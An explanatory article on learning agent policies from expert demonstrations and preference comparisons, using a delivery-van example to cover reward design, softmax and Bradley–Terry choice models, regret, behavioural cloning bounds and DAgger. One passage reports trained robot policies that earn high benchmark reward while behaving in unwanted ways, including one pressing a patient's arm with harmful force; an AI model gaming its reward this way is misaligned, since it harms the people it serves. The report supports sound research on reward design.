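# Learning agent policies from expert demonstrations and preference comparisons

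## Tasks, policies, rewards and the two kinds of data

Demonstrations and preference comparisons are two ways to teach a machine a task without writing down a formula for success. With demonstrations, an expert performs the task and an algorithm learns from the recording. With comparisons, a person looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Both methods are used in robotics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Language model developers also use both. They train a model to reproduce answers that people wrote, then adjust it using people's judgements about which of several answers is best. The result in each case is a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The agent may be a robot arm, a car or a program that writes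 text.

### A van and three roads

A delivery van can take any of three roads from its depot to a customer. The score for a trip is minus the minutes it takes, minus w for every pedestrian block, which is a stretch of road crowded with people on foot. The weight w is how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid one such block, and its true value is 5. The learner knows the minutes, the blocks and the form of the formula, but not w. The expert takes the main road.

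| Road | Minutes | Pedestrian blocks | Return when w = 5 | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 12 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| Side street | 9 | 1 | −14 | −2 |
| Market street | 8 | 2 | −18 | −6 |

The last two columns need some vocabulary. Researchers usually set up a problem like this as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the van standing at the depot. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning into market street. The transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Turning into market street nearly always puts the van there, but occasionally a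 parked lorry leaves it stuck at the junction. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the van reached that state.

A policy, written π(a | s), can be as simple as "at the depot, take the main road". It can also involve chance, such as taking the main road nine times in ten and the side street otherwise. A trajectory is a whole run of states and actions, such as the full trip from depot to door. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the four minutes the van takes to cross the first pedestrian block of Market Street.

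The reward function R(s, a) scores a single step. For the van it is −1 for every minute on the road, with a further −5 whenever the van enters a pedestrian block. The return is the sum of these scores over a run:

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If γ were 0.9 per minute, a penalty ten minutes away would count about a third as much as the same penalty now. Discounting matters mostly for tasks with no natural end, where it keeps the sum finite. A delivery ends, so γ can be 1 here, and the three returns are the plain sums in the table.

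The value of a state under a policy is the expected return, meaning the reward the agent will collect on average from that state onwards if it follows the policy. Always taking the main road gives the depot a value of −12, while choosing among the three roads at random gives it about −14.7. In the first minute, before any pedestrian block, all three roads earn the same reward of −1, so immediate reward, unlike value, gives no reason to pick one over another.

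The optimal value V\*(s) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from s. The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average of V\*(s′) over the possible next states

The difference between the two is the optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). It measures how much expected return an action loses compared with the best one. For the side street, it is −14 − (−12) = −2. The best action has an optimal advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent that had A\* for every state could act optimally by choosing an action whose advantage is zero.

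### Why people don't simply write the reward down

Given the reward and the transition probabilities, the best policy can be computed, at least for small problems. Specifying the reward is harder. If a dispatcher forgets about pedestrians and sets w to 0, the best route is market street, through both crowded blocks. At w = 2 it is the side street, and only above 3 is it the main road. Few dispatchers have ever had to decide how many minutes avoiding a crowd of pedestrians is worth. *RDA* (2026), which presents a system for automating reward design, attributes the general difficulty to encoding several objectives, which often compete, in a single number.

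Real driving has many more of them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car, with interested parties ranging from cyclists to regulators. They then checked the rewards that researchers had actually used, drawing on 19 publications and studying ten closely. One check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which they could do the sum, seven gave the crash the higher return. Another check asks how rare collisions must be before driving scores better than staying parked. All nine set the bar below a rough estimate of how safely drunk 16- and 17-year-olds drive in the United States, and even the strictest would have accepted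 about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where that is hardly a fair standard.)

Thirteen of the 19 publications had added rewards for things that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. These hints are usually reasonable but can be wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also penalises moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. All eight teams that described their procedure to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car's driving looked right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) identifies a weakness of that approach. Designers have particular training scenarios in mind, and a reward that works in those can produce bad behaviour in new ones.

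Language models can now do much of the tuning by writing the reward as code, training a policy on it, inspecting the result and revising the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robots and finds that a policy can score highly and still behave in ways nobody wanted. On a set of humanoid tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that training was not the cause, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, and these earned comparable reward. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The only raters were two of the researchers, so the judgements of naturalness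 are weak evidence, but the force reading does not depend on them.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration dataset D = {τ₁, …, τ_N} is a collection of trajectories, where each trajectory τ records an expert performing the task. Researchers often split the trajectories into pairs of a state and the action the expert took there. The van's dataset would be a log of trips, each with the entry "depot, main road".

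A comparison dataset consists of pairs (σ⁺, σ⁻), in which a person judged segment σ⁺ better than segment σ⁻. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) uses this form, and the same notation covers whole trajectories. For the van, one pair might rank the main road above the side street, and another might rank the side street above market street. The second pair adds information missing from the expert's log, because an expert who always takes the main road never shows which of the other two is worse. Both options in a comparison can be bad. Inferring a reward from either dataset also requires an assumption about how people choose, most often the softmax choice rule, which makes better options exponentially more likely.

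A demonstrator must be able to do the task, and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that this is an obstacle where a robot is awkward to operate or skilled people are scarce. A human arm also moves in ways that a robot arm cannot copy. A judge comparing two results only has to recognise the better one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that, for language models, writing an example answer to every request is tedious, while saying which of two answers is more helpful is much easier.

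One recent study gives mixed evidence on how much easier comparisons are for the teacher than demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by answering comparison questions. They compared the workload ratings with those of 12 people in an earlier study who had taught a robot by guiding its arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparing and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparing and 24.2 for guiding. Chance could easily produce that overall gap in groups this small, and most of it disappeared when physical effort was left out. The people comparing had also received a hint about which aspect of the movement to watch, and such hints lowered the workload within the same study. The result supports the claim that comparisons take less physical effort, but gives little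 reason to think they take less mental effort.

Each comparison also gives the learner at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration contains a decision at every step, so the learner may need a great many comparisons. *SPEAR* (2026), which gets its judgements from a model that interprets images and text, describes human comparisons as costly and slow to collect at scale. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, most robotics research on preferences avoids this expense by using a known reward function to generate the answers. Demonstrations can take almost no extra effort to collect when the expert is doing the task anyway. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) uses trips that people had made with the app's navigation running, with identifying details removed.

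### Three routes from data to policy

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset and trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. In the van example, the policy correctly learns to take the main road from the depot. But the training involves no reward, so if the main road closes, the policy has no basis for choosing between the side street and market street.

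A learner can instead infer a reward and then search for the policy that maximises it. Doing this from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Doing it from comparisons usually involves a reward model, a learned function that stands in for the unknown reward. The extra step helps when circumstances change, because a van with an estimate of w can estimate the reward for a road that the expert never drove. Google Maps works on a version of this problem with about 200 million states, where each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. With a learned reward for every stretch, a standard route-finding algorithm can plan a trip to any destination, whereas a copied policy would need separate instructions for each one. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, routes planned with the learned reward matched the driver's route exactly on 49.6%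 of trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed formula based on travel time and penalties.

The remaining approach fits the policy directly to comparisons. Hejna and colleagues score a segment by how probable its actions are under the current policy, and train the policy until the preferred segments score higher than the rejected ones. If a person prefers the main road to the side street, training raises the van's probability of taking the main road relative to the side street. This method needs neither a reward model nor trial and error, so it is simpler and takes less compute. However, it produces no separate reward that could be reused on a new map.

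Ambiguity can affect any attempt to recover the reward. Every w above 3 makes the main road the best choice, so an expert who always takes the best road will never reveal that the true value of w is 5. Misspecification is a mismatch between reality and the learner's assumptions. For example, the expert may avoid the other two roads only because the van is too wide for them, while the learner assumes the pedestrians are the reason.

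### Four kinds of evidence

A proof shows only what follows from its assumptions. Hejna and colleagues prove that their method recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons from people whose errors follow a particular formula, but they don't prove that people err that way. In simulation, researchers choose the true reward, so they can measure exactly how far a learned policy falls short of it. However, the teacher is often a script that uses that same reward, which *SPEAR* criticises as unrealistic. Studies with people use real judgement, but usually from small groups and in simplified settings. Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated movements because running arbitrary ones on a physical robot is unsafe, and a safety filter would have hidden the bad behaviour that people needed to see in order to reject it. Use in the field involves real users and real consequences,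 but nobody has the true reward to check against. Google's researchers could count how often the system's route matched the one a driver took, but the driver may have taken it out of habit.

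## How an expert's choice is represented

A driver who takes the main road reveals something about what she wants from a trip. To use that information, a learner needs a mathematical representation of her wishes and a rule that connects it to her choice. Researchers have proposed many representations, from a record of behaviour to a set of possible reward functions. For the rule, they nearly always use some version of softmax.

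### What the learner can store

The simplest object is the driver's policy, which is enough for a van to act on but leaves out her reasons.

Visit frequencies describe the same behaviour by where it leads. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define the frequency of a state s and action a as

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γᵗ over all steps t at which the agent is in s and takes a

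The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. (For a task that ends, such as a delivery, plain counts also work.) Multiplying each frequency by the matching reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected return multiplied by 1 − γ. Two policies with equal frequencies therefore have the same expected return under any reward function. The frequencies don't show how the driver would behave in places she never reaches. They also depend on the map, so they change if the customer moves, even when the driver's priorities stay the same.

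A reward function stores the priorities instead. The most compact kind is linear in named features, meaning that a designer lists measurable quantities φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The van's formula has this form, with minutes and pedestrian blocks as features and −1 and −w as weights. A driver who takes the main road nine times in ten and the side street otherwise averages 11.7 minutes and 0.1 blocks per trip. At w = 5, her expected return is −11.7 − 0.5 = −12.2, and nothing else about her driving affects it. The same weights can be applied to new roads, but a linear reward cannot represent a concern that has no feature. If she avoids the side street because of a school, the learner will attribute the whole detour to pedestrians.

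A reward model replaces the list of features with a neural network. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network predicts a reward for each step of a clip, and training adjusts it until the clips that people preferred have the higher totals. People don't have to name the features in advance, but they also can't read the priorities off the network. Because people compare whole clips, their choices don't determine the reward for each step. A side-street trip with a total reward of −14 could consist of nine minutes at −1 each and one block at −5, or of nine minutes at about −1.56 each. The researchers therefore also ask people to label the reason for each preference.

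The optimal advantage function can also serve as a reward. Its sum over a run is zero for an agent that always picks a best action and negative for any other, so maximising the sum leads to optimal behaviour. However, the function depends on the map as well as the driver's priorities. The side street has an advantage of −2 only because the main road is worth −12. If the main road closes, the side street's advantage becomes 0 and market street's becomes −4, even though w is unchanged.

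An ordering records which options are better, but not by how much. Ranking the main road above the side street and the side street above market street omits the fact that the lower gap is twice the upper one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of stating a task without a reward: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. Some tasks stated in these ways can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a task with two states where the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each. In the van example, the dispatcher would want the van to return by a different road from the one it took out, but wouldn't mind which road came first. If both acceptable plans earn the highest possible return, then each road is a best choice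 in each direction, so using the same road twice also earns the highest return. The reward can't rule this out unless the state includes a record of the outward road. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of four policies that no such reward can produce, but that a reward machine, which adds a small memory of past events, can.

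*Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes the feasible reward set as the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimising. For a driver who always takes the best road, the set is every w from 3 upwards. The definition extends to imperfect experts if the learner knows how imperfect they are. Suppose a second driver always takes the side street, and the learner knows that she loses at most 2 compared with the best road. The main road beats the side street by w − 3, so w can be at most 5. Together, the two drivers narrow the range to between 3 and 5. Kim and colleagues build their method on overlaps of this kind, so it depends on the stated limits being right. If the second driver actually loses 4, the true w is 7, which the learner has wrongly excluded.

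### The softmax choice rule

A reward function determines which road is best, but people don't always take the best road. The softmax choice rule gives the probability that a person picks option c from a set of options C:

P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / [the sum of exp(β R(c′)) over every option c′ in C]

Here R(c) is the return of the option and β is the rationality parameter, which controls how strongly the person favours better options. At w = 5 the three roads have returns of −12, −14 and −18. Adding the same number to every return multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so we can use the optimal advantages 0, −2 and −6 instead. With β = 1 their exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.0025, which add up to 1.138. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.88 for the main road, 0.12 for the side street and 0.002 for market street.

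| β | Main road | Side street | Market street | Average loss against the best road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | almost 0 | 0.005 |

Under this rule, a mistake is less likely the more return it loses. Many other formulas would have the same property, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this one from satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They suppose that a person's average return falls short of the best by a fixed amount, as in the last column of the table. Of the many patterns of choice with that average, they take the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c), because it is the most spread out and so adds no further assumption about the person. Maximising entropy with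 the average held fixed gives log P(c) = β R(c) + a constant for every option, and taking exponentials gives the softmax rule, with β determined by the average loss.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the same formula from a version of a consistency requirement called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In this version, the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, not on what else is available. For the van, the odds of the main road against the side street are e², or about 7.4 to 1, and the odds of the side street against market street are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Their product is e⁶, or about 403 to 1, which matches the odds the formula gives for the main road against market street directly. With three or more options, only an exponential function makes these products always match the direct odds, as long as better options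 also get higher probabilities. Pitis presents this as a standard for how an agent should choose and does not claim that people meet it.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) describes random utility models, in which how much a person likes each option varies at random and she picks whichever she likes best at that moment. The softmax rule is the only model in this family that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

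Pitis notes that that property causes problems when options are similar. If the side street has two lanes and the learner counts each as a separate road, the main road's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.79, although the driver faces the same decision.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that choices can fit the rule even if the process behind them calculates no values. Its model also has a separate term for the tendency to repeat the previous action. If repeating the previous day's road is worth an extra 1 to the van's driver, then on the day after a side-street trip she takes the side street with probability 0.27 instead of 0.12. A learner without this term would infer from those days that w is about 4.

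The parameter β is hard to infer because it only appears multiplied by the return. Measuring trips in seconds instead of minutes makes every return 60 times larger, and a β 60 times smaller cancels the change exactly. Similarly, w = 4 with β = 2 gives the same odds between the main road and the side street as w = 5 with β = 1. From that choice alone, a learner can't tell a driver who cares more about pedestrians from one who makes fewer mistakes. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approach is to fix β at one value for all the data. The paper's method varies β so that answers that probably reflect a cognitive bias count for less.

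### The Bradley–Terry model

With only two options, the softmax rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β R(1)) leaves

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(1) − R(2)]))

The main road scores 2 higher than the side street, so with β = 1 a judge prefers it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. This is close to its probability when all three roads are options, because market street had little of the probability there. The side street scores 4 higher than market street, so a judge prefers it with probability 0.98. The formula uses only the difference in scores, so comparisons can't show whether both roads are good or both are terrible.

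The calculation also works in reverse. If judges prefer the main road 88% of the time, the logarithm of the odds, 0.88 to 0.12, is about 2. With β = 1, w − 3 is then about 2, so w is about 5. If the judges never made mistakes, their choices would show only that w is above 3. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses this reverse calculation to train a policy on comparisons of segments. The method asks judges the same question several times and converts the share of votes into an estimate of how much better one segment is.

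Inconsistent answers can be more informative than perfect ones, but only if people's errors follow the formula. The theoretical case for the formula is weaker with two actions than with three roads because, as Pitis notes, any increasing function of the difference meets the consistency requirement when there are only two actions.

### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops

Jeon and colleagues apply the softmax rule to many kinds of feedback in a single framework called reward-rational choice. In each case the person picks from a set of options, sometimes without thinking of it as a choice. A grounding maps each option to robot behaviour, whose return the learner can compute.

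| Feedback | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The preferred trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Stop | Switching the robot off, or doing nothing | The run so far followed by standing still, or the full planned run |

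How much a choice shows about w depends on the other options. A dispatcher who stops the van just before the first crowded block of market street chooses standing still over driving on. Over the eight minutes of the trip, standing still scores −8 and driving on scores −8 − 2w, so the stop shows only that w is above zero. It would show more if the van's formula rewarded delivering the parcel, because the dispatcher would then be giving up that reward. A demonstration of the main road shows that w is at least 3, assuming the driver makes no mistakes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when rewards are linear in features, all four kinds of feedback become linear inequalities on the weights as β grows without limit. Each inequality requires the preferred trajectory to score at least as well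 as the alternative.

With a finite β, each piece of feedback has a probability under each candidate reward, and the learner can combine several pieces by multiplying their probabilities, assuming they are independent given the reward. Suppose w is either 2 or 5, equally likely at first, and β = 1. A driver takes the main road with probability 0.21 if w is 2 and 0.88 if w is 5, so one main-road trip raises the probability that w is 5 from 50% to 81%. If someone then judges the side street better than market street, which has probability 0.73 if w is 2 and 0.98 if w is 5, the probability that w is 5 rises to 85%.

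The learner's inference can be wrong if it assumes the wrong set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes the options behind a demonstration. If the van is too wide for the other two roads, the driver's trip contains no information about pedestrians, but a learner that assumes three options will still move to 81%.

Demonstrations also create a practical problem, because the denominator of the softmax rule runs over every trajectory the expert could have performed. For a walking robot there are far too many to add up. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid the sum by using only trajectories that somebody has recorded. They express feedback as partial orderings, which are rankings that may leave some pairs unranked. Each recorded trajectory τ then counts as a choice from a set that contains τ itself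 and everything ranked below it:

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / [exp(β R(τ)) + the sum of exp(β R(τ′)) over every τ′ ranked below τ]

Suppose the expert demonstrates the main road, the agent tries the side street, and someone records market street as an example of what not to do. The ranking from best to worst is main road, side street, market street. At w = 5, its probability is 0.88 (the probability of choosing the main road from all three) times 0.98 (the probability of choosing the side street from the remaining two), or about 0.86. A single comparison is a ranking of two items, so the formula is again Bradley–Terry.

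This approach accommodates failed and ranked demonstrations more naturally than reward-rational choice does, but it requires a new assumption. LEOPARD, the learning algorithm that Brown and colleagues build on it, ranks good demonstrations above whatever the agent does and failed ones below it. The first ranking becomes wrong if the agent ends up better than the expert. The second can be wrong if the agent's attempts are as bad as the failed demonstrations. This could happen in a task where the agent learns to walk along a cliff edge, so Brown and colleagues did not rank those two groups against each other in that task.

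### What a person compares

For a complete trip, the return is the obvious number to use in these formulas. But people usually judge short segments, and it is less clear how they score behaviour that stops before the trip ends. Researchers have proposed several statistics for scoring segments. In the table, γ is 1, "start" and "end" are the first and last states of the segment, and V\* and Q\* are the optimal values.

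| Statistic | Formula | What the judge needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | The sum of the rewards in the segment | The rewards |
| Regret | The sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps, which is minus the sum of the optimal advantages | How good each action was compared with the best one |
| Change in expected return | Partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start) | What the best policy would earn from the start and from the end |
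| Bootstrapped return | Partial return + V(end) | Nothing for certain, since V is the judge's own estimate of future reward |

Any of these can replace R in the Bradley–Terry model, with a minus sign for regret because less of it is better.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), which proposed regret, gives an example with two two-step segments in which every step has a reward of −1. Both have a partial return of −2, but one consists entirely of best actions and the other entirely of worse ones. Suppose the goal is five steps away at the start, so V\*(start) = −5. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the values of the states in between cancel, and regret is V\*(start) minus the partial return minus V\*(end). Two steps towards the goal leave three to go, so the regret is −5 + 2 + 3 = 0. Two steps away from it leave seven,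 so the regret is −5 + 2 + 7 = 4. With β = 1, the probability that a judge picks the segment that approaches the goal is 50% if the judge compares partial returns and 98% if the judge compares regret.

In another example from Knox and colleagues, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping such a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a segment, so the first segment has the higher partial return. They suspect that most readers would prefer the second, and in their own data regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did.

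The three complete van trips all start at the depot and end at the customer's door, so their regrets of 0, 2 and 6 differ by exactly as much as their returns.

Regret and change in expected return differ only when outcomes depend partly on chance. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 100 loses 0.9 on average. Buying it has a regret of 0.9 even if it wins, while the change in expected return for a winning ticket is +99. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a vehicle that can enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random, with a large penalty at one of the exits. A lucky trip through the tunnel scores better on change in expected return than a sensible trip that avoids it, but worse on regret.

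Regret also requires the judge to recognise a good action, and judges can be mistaken about how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose bootstrapped return for this reason. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. A judge who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left leads back in on the right will approve of a segment that heads for the left edge. A learner that assumes regret and has a correct map has to infer that the judge likes the left edge for its own sake. With bootstrapped return, the learner can account for the judge's mistake in V without changing the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an everyday example in which someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy.

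A judge's rating also depends on who they assume will act next. Assmus and colleagues object that people often don't know the best policy, and instead assume that judges estimate, with some error, how the policy they are shown would continue. For example, a beginner who stumbles into a winning chess position rates highly if the judge assumes perfect play from there, and lower if the judge assumes the beginner will finish the game. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the argument for considering future outcomes to language models that reason in steps. If the only reward comes with the final answer, two unfinished solutions have the same partial return, even when a reader can see that one is on the right track.

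The choice of statistic changes what a learned score means, even when the fitting procedure stays the same. Negative regret is the sum of the optimal advantages, so it has the same form as a partial return with A\* in place of the reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that if people's answers follow regret but the learner fits a score for each step as though they followed partial return, that score approximates the optimal advantage. An agent that maximises it will still behave optimally on the same roads, but after a road closure the score is out of date, while a true estimate of w would still be valid.

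## What is proved about copying an expert's actions

Behavioural cloning skips the question of what the expert wants and fits a policy to the recorded actions. For N recorded pairs of a state s and an expert action a, training minimises the log loss

L(π) = −(1/N) × the sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs

Suppose a driver took the main road on nine trips and the side street on one. A policy that gives the main road probability 0.9 and the side street 0.1 has a loss of 0.33, while a policy that gives each of them 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The first policy has the lowest possible loss on this log because it matches the nine-to-one split. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, researchers often minimise the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions instead.

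Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will be used on examples like those it was trained on. A policy breaks this assumption because its actions determine which states it reaches next. If a policy driving a van has to make 100 turns and gets one wrong, it ends up on a street the expert never drove down. It has no training examples from that street, so its next turn may well be wrong too. This is called compounding error, and most of the theory of behavioural cloning concerns how much it can reduce the policy's return.

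### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, a cloned policy's loss over T steps can grow with the square of T. The loss is at most T²ε, where ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits.

It follows from looking at the first mistake. Assume that the expert always acts the same way in a given state, and let e_t be the learner's error rate at step t in the expert's states. Until its first mistake, the learner is exactly where the expert would have been, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most e_t. At worst, the learner then loses that step and every later one, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

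expected loss ≤ e₁ × T + e₂ × (T − 1) + … + e_T × 1 ≤ T × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = T²ε

The last equality holds because ε is the average of the e_t.

With an error rate of 0.001 at every step and a run of 100 steps, the middle expression is 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5 steps lost if the learner never recovers from its first mistake. If it recovers at once, each mistake loses one step, and the expected loss is 0.1 steps. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the loss without recovery but only doubles the loss with recovery.

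The full bound, T²ε, is 10 here. A policy reaches it if it takes the first turn wrongly one time in ten and makes no other mistakes on the expert's route. Its average error rate is 0.001, but each wrong first turn can lead to a loss on all 100 steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to examples where the loss grows quadratically with T, so a better bound needs further assumptions or different data.

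### Letting the learner make mistakes while the expert watches

The quadratic bound uses the learner's error rate in the states the expert visits, but the learner has to act in the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for a policy whose error rate is ε in its own states. If one wrong action can increase the total loss by at most u when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the policy's total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

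To see why, imagine repeating the same trip with different drivers. The expert drives the whole first trip. On the second, the learner takes one step before handing over to the expert, then two steps on the third, and so on until the learner drives the whole way. Consecutive trips differ only in who acts at one step, so the return falls by at most u times the probability that the learner errs at that step, and the T differences add up to at most uTε. If the expert can always get the van back on course while losing only three steps, u is 3 and the earlier example loses at most 0.3 steps. If nobody can recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

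Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), aims for a low error rate in the learner's own states:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner acts, and its mistakes take it to states that the expert never visited.
3. The expert labels each state that the learner reached with the action she would have taken there.
4. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole pool.
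5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the learner keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

The proof treats each repetition as one round of an online learning problem, where a policy's loss is its error in the states that the current policy visited. Training on the pool means choosing the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. For a suitable class of loss functions, the average loss of the successive policies approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Each policy's loss in its own round is its error in the states it visits, so at least one policy must do nearly as well in those states as the best single policy does on the pooled data. If the best single policy's error on the pooled data is ε_N, the final loss is at most uTε_N plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

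The loss is now linear in T, but the expert has to label states on demand, often without being in control. A driver, for example, may find it hard to say how far she would have turned the wheel. The bound also depends on ε_N being small, which requires a policy that can copy the expert in all the states the learner visits.

### Longer demonstrations also contain more data

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits Foster and colleagues (2024) with showing that minimising log loss can remove the adverse effect of long runs when actions are discrete. The expert doesn't have to provide extra labels. The older bound holds ε fixed while T grows, but a longer demonstration also records more decisions, which can make ε smaller.

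If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, the log loss summed over a run is −log of the probability that the learner would choose all of the expert's actions in that run. Since 1 − x is never more than −log x, the probability that the learner departs from the expert's run is no greater than the summed loss. If that sum averages 0.02, the learner matches the whole run at least 98% of the time, regardless of the run's length. A departure can lose at most the whole return, so the learner's expected return falls below the expert's by at most 2% of the largest possible return.

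The sum also shrinks at a rate that need not depend on T. In the form given in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025), the distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's falls in proportion to log|Π| / n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The expert's own policy must be one of these, and log|Π| must be small compared with n. If the learner fits a separate policy for every step, log|Π| grows with T, so the rate again depends on the length of the run.

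### When no available policy matches the expert

A driver who checks her mirrors may brake for a cyclist coming up behind. A learner with only a forward camera cannot copy this reaction, however many trips it studies, because its camera doesn't show the cyclist.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied this kind of mismatch on simulated walking and running tasks. Their experts had access to the simulator's full state, while the learners usually saw only the three most recent frames. They varied the length of the run from 50 to 450 steps and divided the reward by the length, so a loss that still rose with length would indicate compounding. The loss rose strongly for behavioural cloning and less for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little such dependence in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues therefore suggest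 that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding than a shortage of data. However, they are comparing two separate sets of experiments, which may differ in other ways too.

They also prove that misspecification can produce this dependence. Suppose the sensor gives a misleading reading with probability δ at each step. In a deterministic world, earlier readings help the learner work out the true state, and the unavoidable part of the loss stays proportional to δ. If the state is instead reshuffled at random at every step, earlier readings are useless. Song and colleagues construct a case of this kind where the gap between the learner's runs and the expert's grows in proportion to δT until it levels off, however many frames the learner sees.

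In experiments with random motor noise, the best expert to copy was one trained with more noise than the learner would face. This may be because such an expert acts similarly in similar states, so a learner that confuses two states makes a smaller mistake.

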